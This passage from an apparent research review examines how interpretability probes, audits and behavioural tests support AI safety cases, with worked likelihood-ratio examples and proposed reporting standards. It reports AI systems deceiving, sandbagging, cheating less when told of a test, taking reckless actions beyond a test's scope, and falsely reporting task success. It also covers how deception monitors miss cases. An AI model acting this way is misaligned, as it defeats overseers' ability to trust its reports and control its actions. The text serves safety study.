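Wu's team used a stricter test, turning each explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than it takes to try every input. Across 100 networks, trying every input took an average of 2.20 seconds and showed 100 per cent accuracy. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0 per cent. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average, with close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 per cent for the others.

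The team inspected the networks with no guarantee and found that many did not match the new account. It claims to understand only about half of the 100. But a guarantee of zero does not prove an explanation wrong, because translating it into a program can lose useful information.

The later teams used the same task and architecture as Chughtai and colleagues, so Lan and colleagues are only partly right that inconsistent methods made the first two papers incomparable. The teams differed in which patterns they looked for and what they accepted as confirmation, and they had no common test of whether an explanation was complete. As a result, it took a third paper to show that the first two had each found part of the same structure in a network with a single hidden layer.

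### SAE features that come and go

Researchers who train an SAE must choose how many features it will have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested how this choice affects the features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same model. If a new feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

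The team compared eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and two for Google's newer Gemma 2. The larger SAEs had both kinds of feature. Lin and Liu report that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from the smaller one.

A larger SAE can replace a smaller one's features with combinations of them, rather than only adding new features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine features, one for each combination, and need only one. The sparsity penalty in SAE training favours the nine features, even though they add no information and none of them represents "blue" on its own. When Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the features of another SAE, a feature for Einstein split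 into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

If no SAE feature matches a concept, it is risky to conclude that the model lacks that concept. The SAE may be too small to include it, or large enough to have merged it with others. If a paper states the number of features, readers can see this risk, but they still won't know which size is right. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

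### What a shared benchmark has fixed

Researchers have often tested new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark with four standard tasks, including arithmetic and the Mary and John sentences. Each input comes with a fixed set of alternative inputs for activation patching, because the alternative partly determines what the experiment tests. For example, if researchers replace a name with a random one, they are testing whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name.

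The benchmark also clears up a confusion about faithfulness, a common score for circuits:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is the model's preference for one answer over another, and "nothing" means the model with every component disabled. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, f is 0.75. If the circuit leaves out some components that make the model worse, f might rise to 1.2. That is a good result for a researcher who wants to find the helpful components, but an error of 0.2 for one who wants to explain what the full model does.

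Mueller and colleagues use a separate score for each purpose. They calculate both scores from ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's connections, so a team cannot report only the size that looks best. They also keep some test data private. For the Mary and John task, this data uses names missing from the public data. The private data has the same purpose as the reflections that crystallographers hold out to calculate R-free, but the competing teams never see it.

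On the benchmark, features from SAEs, a popular method, were no better than the model's own neurons at locating concepts. Barez and colleagues say that papers often omit baselines, including comparisons with neurons.

However, MIB ranks methods and does not check the claims in published papers. Its scores also don't show whether a high-scoring circuit is the only one that fits, except in a network that the team trained to contain a known circuit, where researchers can count how many of the correct connections a method finds. The largest ordinary language model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable current models are likely to have. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still found that different methods use incompatible metrics.

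### What fuller reporting would cure

Requiring authors to disclose more would solve some of these problems. If the concept-removal project had included its attack code, other researchers could have repeated the experiment. If the AI agent had reported using only 20 examples, readers would have known why the rerun gave a different correlation.

A rule that requires a null baseline improves the report and also makes the team run another experiment. That experiment would not improve the sentiment probe, but the team could no longer present the probe's accuracy as evidence of what BERT had learned.

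Listing an assumption does not make it true. If Wang and colleagues had stated their assumption that patching would not activate parallel pathways, it might still have been false, but other researchers would have known to test it. STREGA's disclosure rule on ancestry has the same limit.

Disclosure helps least when an explanation is incomplete or not unique. In the permutation dispute, Stander and colleagues published their code and used the same task and architecture as Chughtai and colleagues, but the two teams still disagreed. Chughtai and colleagues could have shown readers the gap in their explanation by stating more plainly that they had not worked out how the network multiplied its matrices. To fill that gap, Wu and colleagues had to find a structure that both earlier teams had overlooked.

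## What a safety case needs from an interpretability result

An interpretability result can survive a rerun of its code and a comparison with random networks and still be weak evidence that a model is safe. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the result is if the safety claim is true than if it is false.

### How much a silent probe proves

Take the claim that a model has no hidden objective, and suppose that a probe for deception raised no alarm during testing. The likelihood ratio for this silence is

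ratio = P(silence if there is no hidden objective) / P(silence if there is one).

If the ratio is 1, the silence provides no evidence about the claim. Otherwise, the new odds that the claim is true are the old odds multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose experts put the chance of a hidden objective at 10 per cent before the test, so the odds are 9 to 1 that there is none. Suppose also that the probe misses 5 per cent of models that have a hidden objective and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of models that don't. A negative result is then 19.8 times (0.99/0.05) as likely for a model without a hidden objective as for a model with one. If the probe finds nothing, the odds rise to about 178 to 1, and the chance of a hidden objective falls to about 0.6 per cent.

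The probe's error rates come from other models, however. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it does not transfer to the new model and instead raises an alarm 1 per cent of the time whatever that model is like. If the model has a hidden objective, the probability of silence is now

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.332.

The ratio drops to about 3, and finding no sign of a hidden objective lowers the chance that one exists only to about 3.6 per cent. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

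| Assumption | Chance of a hidden objective after silence | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is certain to transfer | 0.6% | 91% |
| 30% chance that it does not transfer | 3.6% | 88% |
| 30% chance, but it never misses when it does transfer | 3.2% | 89% |
| 10% chance that it does not transfer | 1.6% | 90% |

Making the probe perfect on the researchers' own models hardly helps, but cutting the transfer risk to 10 per cent more than halves the remaining chance of a hidden objective. Running the 5 per cent probe many times doesn't help enough either. A probe that does not transfer behaves the same way whether or not there is a hidden objective, so no number of runs without an alarm can bring the chance below 3.2 per cent. A paper that reports only the probe's error rates therefore leaves out the most important number, the transfer risk. Transfer risk makes much less difference when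 the probe raises an alarm, which is strong evidence of a hidden objective in every row.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same ratio to behavioural tests. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 2,000 prompts rather than 1 in 1,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, has a ratio of only 1.3. If the rates are ten times higher, at 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, 138 clean prompts give a ratio of 2 and 458 give a ratio of 10. Behavioural tests of a practical size can therefore support claims about common harms but are very weak evidence about rare ones.

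A test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply needs far fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. But if the campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety. An attack's success rate against unsafe models is hard to interpret without its rate against safe ones, and the same is true of a probe's detection rate.

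### Deception probes in new settings

The 5 and 1 per cent error rates in the example are close to some published results. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes on realistic scenarios in which a model conceals something. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, report that these probes distinguished honest from strategically deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

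A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still miss most cases at the strict false-alarm rate a developer would use, because AUROC summarises performance over every possible alarm threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) took records of Google's Gemini working as an agent, replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model's activations. Its probe for falsification had a similar AUROC, 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of cases when false alarms were allowed on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when they were allowed on 1 per cent. In the worked example, a negative result from a probe that caught 18.9 per cent of cases would lower the chance of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to only about 8.3 per cent, even with no transfer risk.

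The unit of the false-alarm rate also matters, because if each turn has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a 50-turn task has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one. The probe read GLM's activations rather than Gemini's. Its success shows that one model's activations can reveal falsification in another model's record, which is useful for monitoring but is not direct evidence of what Gemini represented internally.

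Probes may also be too specialised. Researchers often train them on a pair of contrasting instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to particular kinds raised it by 0.108. The team chose those matches after seeing the results, so the larger gain is an upper bound. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer could reach it by knowing the kind of deception in advance, but a developer looking for an unknown objective usually won't know this.

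SAE features have a mixed record. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), models lied plainly in a game, but features with names such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions responded reliably. The features came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and software had generated their names. A monitor that relied on those names would usually have missed the lies.

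By contrast, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few features that switched almost completely on or off when researchers told a model to deceive. The team picked the features that differed most between truthful and deceptive inputs, regardless of the features' names. These features might respond to the instruction itself and miss a lie the model told without being instructed to. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on SAE features with probes on raw activations, using one layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The SAE features gave no clear overall improvement, though some probes did better with them when the lies involved pressure to cause harm.

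### Audits of planted objectives

To measure how often an audit misses a hidden objective, researchers need models that they know have one. Marks and colleagues made such a model in 2025 by training it to exploit flaws in how training rewards a model's answers, and then to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), which extends the method to a wider range of planted behaviours.

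This game is some of the best evidence that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but it is weaker evidence of how much the interpretability tools helped. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with these tools did much better than the team that was denied access to data, so the teams differed in more than their tools. Four teams are also too few to estimate a miss rate. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 99 per cent for the true success rate.

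Other games show where behavioural audits fail. *AuditBench* cites work by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could see only a model's inputs and outputs could not identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent tried to find biases that researchers had planted in a set of models. When it had only behavioural tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often each model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Internal evidence could therefore add most when a model does not write down its reasons, provided interpretability tools still work in those cases.

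If the objective that a safety case is concerned with exists, nobody planted it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that audit results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the target model, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Planted objectives are still valuable, as simulated effects were in the large test of depression genes. An audit that misses them should not reassure anyone. Finding them in many models, trained in different ways, gives some reason to put the transfer risk below 30 per cent, but can't reduce it to zero.

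### Internal evidence in system cards

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two models, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the evaluation awareness score was 6 or more. This share was higher than for earlier models, for which cheema quotes 36 per cent (Opus 5.5), 35 per cent (Mythos 5.1) and 32 per cent (Opus 5). A score from 2 to 5 means that the internal signs were weak or had no connection to anything the model did.

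Readers can see that the share has risen. To judge the strength of the evidence, they would also need to know how often a transcript scores 6 or more when awareness had no effect on the model's choices. They cannot rescore the transcripts without the internal readings.

However, outsiders can test the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect is real, it weakens behavioural evidence. A single clean run is about 1.5 times as likely from a model that never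 cheats as from Fable 5.2 without the added line, but only about 1.1 times as likely with it.

Anthropic also uses internal evidence to interpret a model's visible actions. Its card for Mythos 5, an earlier model, reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for the still earlier Mythos Preview, describes internal signs of concealment and rule-breaking during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed none. Both findings claim that something was present during a known event, so they depend much less on what the tools might have missed. They still depend on whether a feature or direction that researchers call "concealment" tracks concealment.

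Model behaviour has visibly affected Anthropic's overall risk rating. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported on tests in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

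Readers cannot recalculate a rating like this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the newest model's misalignment risk is low, but says such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, usually a good one.

| Evidence | What an outsider can check | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more | Whether the share rose between models | Whether the readings justify the scores |
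| Signs that a model knew it was breaking rules | Whether the interpretation fits the reported behaviour | Whether the internal signs mean what Anthropic thinks |
| Less cheating when told of a test | The result itself, by repeating the experiment | How the model recognises a test internally |
| A "low" overall risk rating | Whether the published argument is coherent | How much each piece of evidence contributed |

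Professional evaluators get more access than the public. To review how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also had API access to the model for ten business days, with the model's written reasoning visible. That is enough to run behavioural tests, but not to check a probe. Jurkovic and colleagues note that Anthropic has since announced broader access to information for independent evaluators than they had when reviewing its August risk report.

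### How reviewers weighed DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the case, causing such harm would require both stealth equal to that of the best humans and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. The evidence was almost entirely behavioural, and none of it came from interpretability. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case and describe their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

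For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because they thought numbers would be highly subjective. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use, where it might have more tools, a longer memory or more information. Transfer risk weakens the evidence from these behavioural tests, just as it weakens the evidence from a probe that detects nothing.

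Some of the tests could not distinguish between the explanations. For example, one stealth test required a long-term strategy, so a model might fail it simply because it was bad at planning. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests, those that involved covering tracks and evading a monitor, gave meaningful support to the claim.

The tests also overlapped. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests examined whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, and the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eleven independent tests would give a combined ratio of about 86, but three would give only 3.4. A developer that runs several probes trained on similar data could overcount its evidence in the same way.

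Even a perfect set of behavioural tests would not have shown whether a model that fails to act on its situation doesn't understand it or understands it and chooses not to act. DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging was possible but did not rule it out. The reviewers listed the lack of interpretability methods among the weaknesses of the case, since looking inside the model might help to tell these explanations apart.

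The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the tests from several angles, but said its outputs were not directly useful. The same seems true of the worked example. Nobody knows the prior chance of a hidden objective to within a few percentage points, so a company should not base its decision to release a model on the final figure of 3.6 per cent. The calculation is more useful for showing which unknown to investigate next.

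The reviewers also complained that DeepMind had cited evidence for claims without explaining why it supported them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found the same fault in a published outline of a safety case covering cyberattacks. Their broader objection is that AI safety cases tend to rest on testers having found nothing wrong with the system. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only one part of the argument for their safety. By that standard, a probe that detected nothing could support a safety case but could not replace evidence about how the developer trained and controlled the model.

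### Whether internal evidence is necessary or convincing

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective throughout testing produces the same results as a model without one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and more tests of the same kind don't help. They accept behavioural evidence for more limited claims, such as bounds on demographic bias. They think interpretability is too immature to provide the missing verification alone, and propose a pilot scheme to give outside evaluators some internal evidence.

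Their argument is hard to fault for a model that hides perfectly. But real models may slip, and passing a test that would probably have caught a slip pushes the ratio above 1. Internal evidence has a similar problem, because a probe that does not transfer gives the same readings for both models.

In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that evidence from a model's internals would persuade enough people to act. It imagines a deception probe that fires more often when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape. If nobody can point to anything harmful the model has done, decision-makers are unlikely to make a large sacrifice, such as withdrawing the model, even if the method has strong support. They would want at least some behavioural evidence they could understand for themselves.

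Redwood Research is mainly concerned with alarms, and Seth and Sankarapu with absence claims, so their positions are easier to reconcile than they look. After an alarm, investigators can use the internal reading to look for an input that makes the model visibly misbehave. They have to limit the search, since Redwood Research warns that enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence can also help settle whether a known act of sabotage was deliberate, much as Anthropic used it to interpret Mythos 5's reckless actions. When a probe raises no alarm, investigators have no such lead. Anyone who relies on that result has to trust the probe's record on other models, so for an absence claim that record has to be public or open to a trusted reviewer.

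Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will be highly reliable for superintelligent systems. He once believed that interpretability offered a realistic route to reliable safeguards, but now thinks its tools have errors that are as hard to remove as the flaws in behavioural tests. He says research by large numbers of advanced AI systems could change this, but he cannot predict what it would find.

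Nanda still wants developers to use both kinds of evidence, because their errors may differ. Suppose a probe and a set of behavioural tests each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If they fail independently, their combined ratio is 9, and two clean results lower the chance of a hidden objective from 10 to about 1.2 per cent. If whatever lets a model fool the behavioural tests also lets it evade the probe, the chance stays near the 3.6 per cent reached after one clean result.

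## Proposed reporting standards and a worked minimum report

Several groups have drafted parts of a reporting standard that interpretability researchers could use. Three of the proposals deal with interpretability itself. The fourth, STREAM, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It is the most detailed, and some of the researchers who wrote it have compared it with what AI developers publish.

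### STREAM and what developers disclosed

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 things that a developer should disclose when it reports how a model did on a chemical or biological benchmark. They took advice from 23 outside experts and point to CONSORT as an example of a standard that helped an older field. The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what capability the test measures, and what score would suggest that the model has or lacks it.
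- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there were, and who or what marked the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, prompts and tools.
- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did, or some other comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to think about the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

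Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a full version worth one. For example, a developer earns half a point by saying whether a score could be strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. To earn the full point, it must also give the range of scores that would show this and say whether it chose the range before running the test. A developer can withhold hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

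*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025, before the standard came out. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and saying what results would have overturned the conclusion. Individual reports met far fewer criteria than the three combined. Even for its best-documented test, Anthropic's report at least partly met only 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google's met five of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another.

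One of the omissions hid a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of virology troubleshooting. It had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers required every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI disclosed which version it had used, but not how that choice might affect the result.

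Those models are several generations old, but more recent evidence is no better. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template. Some of these settings may be public in documents the database doesn't include. For 98.2 per cent of model and benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no second score to compare it with. Outside evaluators could fill some of the gaps, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers' system cards often mention these evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

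### Three proposals for interpretability

Lin and Liu borrow their rule from econometrics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state the assumptions behind the claim. They want interpretability papers to make five statements:

1. whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. which method supports the causal claim;
3. what that method assumes, in a numbered section that gives reasons for believing each assumption;
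4. for each core assumption, a test of it, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it;
5. how the conclusions would change if a key assumption failed.

They show how this would have worked for the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. The paper would have listed three assumptions: that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not switch on a parallel one, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. It would then have tested the first two. The rule has a large gap, however, because it applies only to causal claims. A probe that predicts deception reports an association, so its developers could say nothing about their assumptions and still comply.

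Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as evidence that reporting guidelines work, but think interpretability should arrive at its guidelines through use. Instead of a list, they propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that would not fill a paper. Anyone could propose a guideline, such as running every method on a null baseline, and others would argue for or against it with experiments hosted on the platform. The platform would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If someone disproved an assumption, everyone following a claim that relied on it would get a warning.

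Such guidelines could change faster than CONSORT, which went 15 years between its last two revisions. But the platform needs active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet recruited any. They hope public profiles will give researchers credit for reviewing, but this is untested. When journals sent reminders to unpaid peer reviewers, trial reports did not clearly improve.

The most demanding proposal comes from Seth and Sankarapu, who specify a pilot scheme in six parts:

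1. **A claim that test cases can settle.** Their example is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon.
2. **Three lines of evidence.** The developer supplies a probe that predicts which prompts call for a refusal, a patching experiment that finds the components refusals depend on, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training.
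3. **Floors set in advance by an independent party.** The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95. Disabling the components must shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison must show some increase after training.
4. **Reproduction in a secure enclave.** This is a protected computing environment in which an outside verifier can rerun the code without being able to copy the model's weights or training data.
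5. **A fixed computing budget**, for example one day on one H100 chip.
6. **Publication whatever the result.**

Seth and Sankarapu think verifiers could already run probes and small patching experiments in enclaves on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Patching a model with more than 400 billion parameters in an enclave is not yet practical. The comparison before and after training also requires the base model, which companies may not want to share.

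The first part of the scheme excludes the claims that worry them most, those about whether a model has a hidden objective. Nobody has test cases that can settle such a claim, so a developer could not submit one in the required form. The pilot could still show whether outsiders can reproduce interpretability evidence.

| Proposal | Applies to | Fixed before the results | What outsiders can check | Minimum performance |
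|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Nothing, but the report says whether thresholds were | The published description | None |
| Lin and Liu | Causal claims in papers | Nothing | The stated assumptions | None |
| Lan and colleagues | Any interpretability result | Nothing | Code and data that researchers post | None |
| Seth and Sankarapu | One safety property of one model | Floors and computing budget | Every line of evidence, in an enclave | Three floors |

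None of the four requires researchers to count all the analyses they tried.

### What an AUROC of 0.95 leaves open

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores three deceptive responses at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest responses at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each deceptive response with each honest one gives 12 pairs. The deceptive response scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

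This calculation doesn't account for how common deception is. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and the scores for both kinds of response follow bell curves of the same width. An AUROC of 0.95 then means the two averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart. The table shows what happens as the developer raises the alarm threshold.

| False-alarm rate | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
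|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 22 of 100 | 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 8 of 100 | 100 | 7.5% |

At the 1 per cent rate, reviewers would read about 200 alarms for every real one and the probe would still miss half of the deceptive responses. A probe that meets the floor can therefore be of little use for finding rare deception.

Real scores may not follow bell curves. For the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, which had an AUROC of 0.979, the same model predicts a catch rate of 71 per cent at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but the probe caught 18.9 per cent. In the worst case, the floor guarantees no detection at low false-alarm rates. A probe could score every deceptive response above 95 per cent of honest ones but below the other 5 per cent, which might be fiction or role-play. It would have an AUROC of exactly 0.95 and catch no deception at any false-alarm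 rate below 5 per cent.

A better minimum would specify a detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate should depend on how rare the property is and how many alarms people can review. A team would need about 30,000 honest responses without a single alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000.

The other two floors are also weak. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across sets of prompts, a drop of only 0.3 points is 1.5 standard deviations. Even a large effect does not establish what a component does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a role to a component just because the behaviour depends on it and a probe can read the relevant information there. In the comparison before and after training, measurement error alone would produce an increase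 about half the time if training had changed nothing.

### Nine items for a minimum report

The following list is this reference's own synthesis of the four proposals and the older standards, and no organisation has adopted it. Each item addresses an earlier failure.

1. **The exact claim and model version.** The Duke team checked its cisplatin test on ovarian cancer, and doctors then used it on lung cancer patients.
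2. **The plan and thresholds, fixed beforehand.** Most of the trials that the COMPare team checked had departed from their planned outcomes without saying so.
3. **Everything tried and dropped.** Unpublished trials helped make antidepressants look about a third more effective than they were.
4. **The number of features searched.** Researchers who could test many variants of a gene kept finding one that seemed to cause depression.
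5. **A null baseline.** Neuroscientists found apparent responses to human emotions in the brain of a dead salmon.
6. **Held-out and transfer results.** The team behind the false MsbA structure tested it on reflections that were closely related to the ones it had fitted.
7. **Error rates with intervals.** Typical candidate-gene studies were far too small to detect realistic effects.
8. **Assumptions, and what follows if they fail.** A European study of the Duke method assumed that its two groups differed only in treatment, but the laboratory had used a different scanner for each.
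9. **Artefacts deposited.** Outside analysts could not reproduce ten of 18 microarray results, mainly because data were missing.

### The list filled in for a deception probe

Suppose a developer wants to use a probe in the safety case for a fictional model, Heron 3, which carries out office tasks. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and version | In the 14 September build of Heron 3, the probe detects final reports that say an action succeeded when the model had already seen it fail. It does not cover omissions, evasive wording or hidden objectives. |
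| Plan and thresholds | Registered on 2 October, before the final test: one layer, and an alarm threshold set for 0.1% false alarms per task. The probe passes if the 95% interval for its detection rate lies wholly above 60%. |
| Tried and dropped | 72 probes (12 layers, three training sets, two designs). The team also excluded 60 of 460 false reports because two people disagreed on how to label them. |
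| Features searched | 65,536 SAE features. Four passed a corrected threshold and one of these held up on new tasks. The final probe does not use it. |
| Null baseline | AUROC of 0.96, against 0.74 for the best of 99 copies with random weights (p = 0.01). A classifier that read only the text caught 55% of false reports at the same false-alarm rate. |
| Held-out and transfer results | The probe caught 72% of false reports on new tasks and 60% in unfamiliar applications. It caught 9% of omissions. |
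| Error rates | New tasks: 288 of 400 (67–76%). Unfamiliar applications: 60 of 100 (50–69%). Omissions: 9 of 100 (5–16%). False alarms: 12 of 20,000 honest tasks (0.03–0.10%). |
| Assumptions | (a) The probe responds to false reports, not to failed actions. Tested on 2,000 honest reports of failure. If wrong, an alarm shows only that something failed. (b) Heron 3 works the same way in tests and in real use. Untested. If wrong, the detection rate does not apply. (c) No training used the probe's scores. If wrong, a lack of alarms means little. |
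| Artefacts | Public: the plan, code, probe and all scores. Held by an outside evaluator: transcripts, activations and test tasks that the developer has not seen. |

The claim is narrow because "deception" covers several behaviours. *AgentDecept* distinguishes false statements from concealment and from evasive wording. In one of its tests, an agent could not read a return label that a user wanted forwarded. It wrote its own text file under the same name, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. That is a false statement, whereas an agent that said nothing about the problem would be concealing it. A probe's name may not reveal which behaviour it detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and found that some of those presented as deception probes had in effect been trained to detect lies. Such a probe could miss an agent that misleads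 people without saying anything false. The claim should also identify the intended use, which is the first recommendation in Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

Registering the plan is feasible in this field. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE features, set its analysis plan in writing and then published a result opposite to its prediction. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists which of its analyses were registered and which came later. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, in reply to critics who call it pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. At that price, a team could run 100 experiments for $100 and report only the best result.

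The record of what the team tried matters even when every choice was reasonable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) analysed the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 under many defensible combinations of analysis choices, and the claim about the circuit changed in 73 per cent of pairwise comparisons. If the probe in the Heron 3 report had missed all 60 excluded cases, its detection rate would have been 63 per cent, with an interval of 58 to 67, and it would have failed its test. Readers can work this out only because the team reported the exclusions.

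For 65,536 SAE features, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which may miss real but weak features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) offers a more lenient alternative that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. It reports 129 features at a rate of 10 per cent, so about 13 of them could be false. The limit holds on average, so a single search may exceed it.

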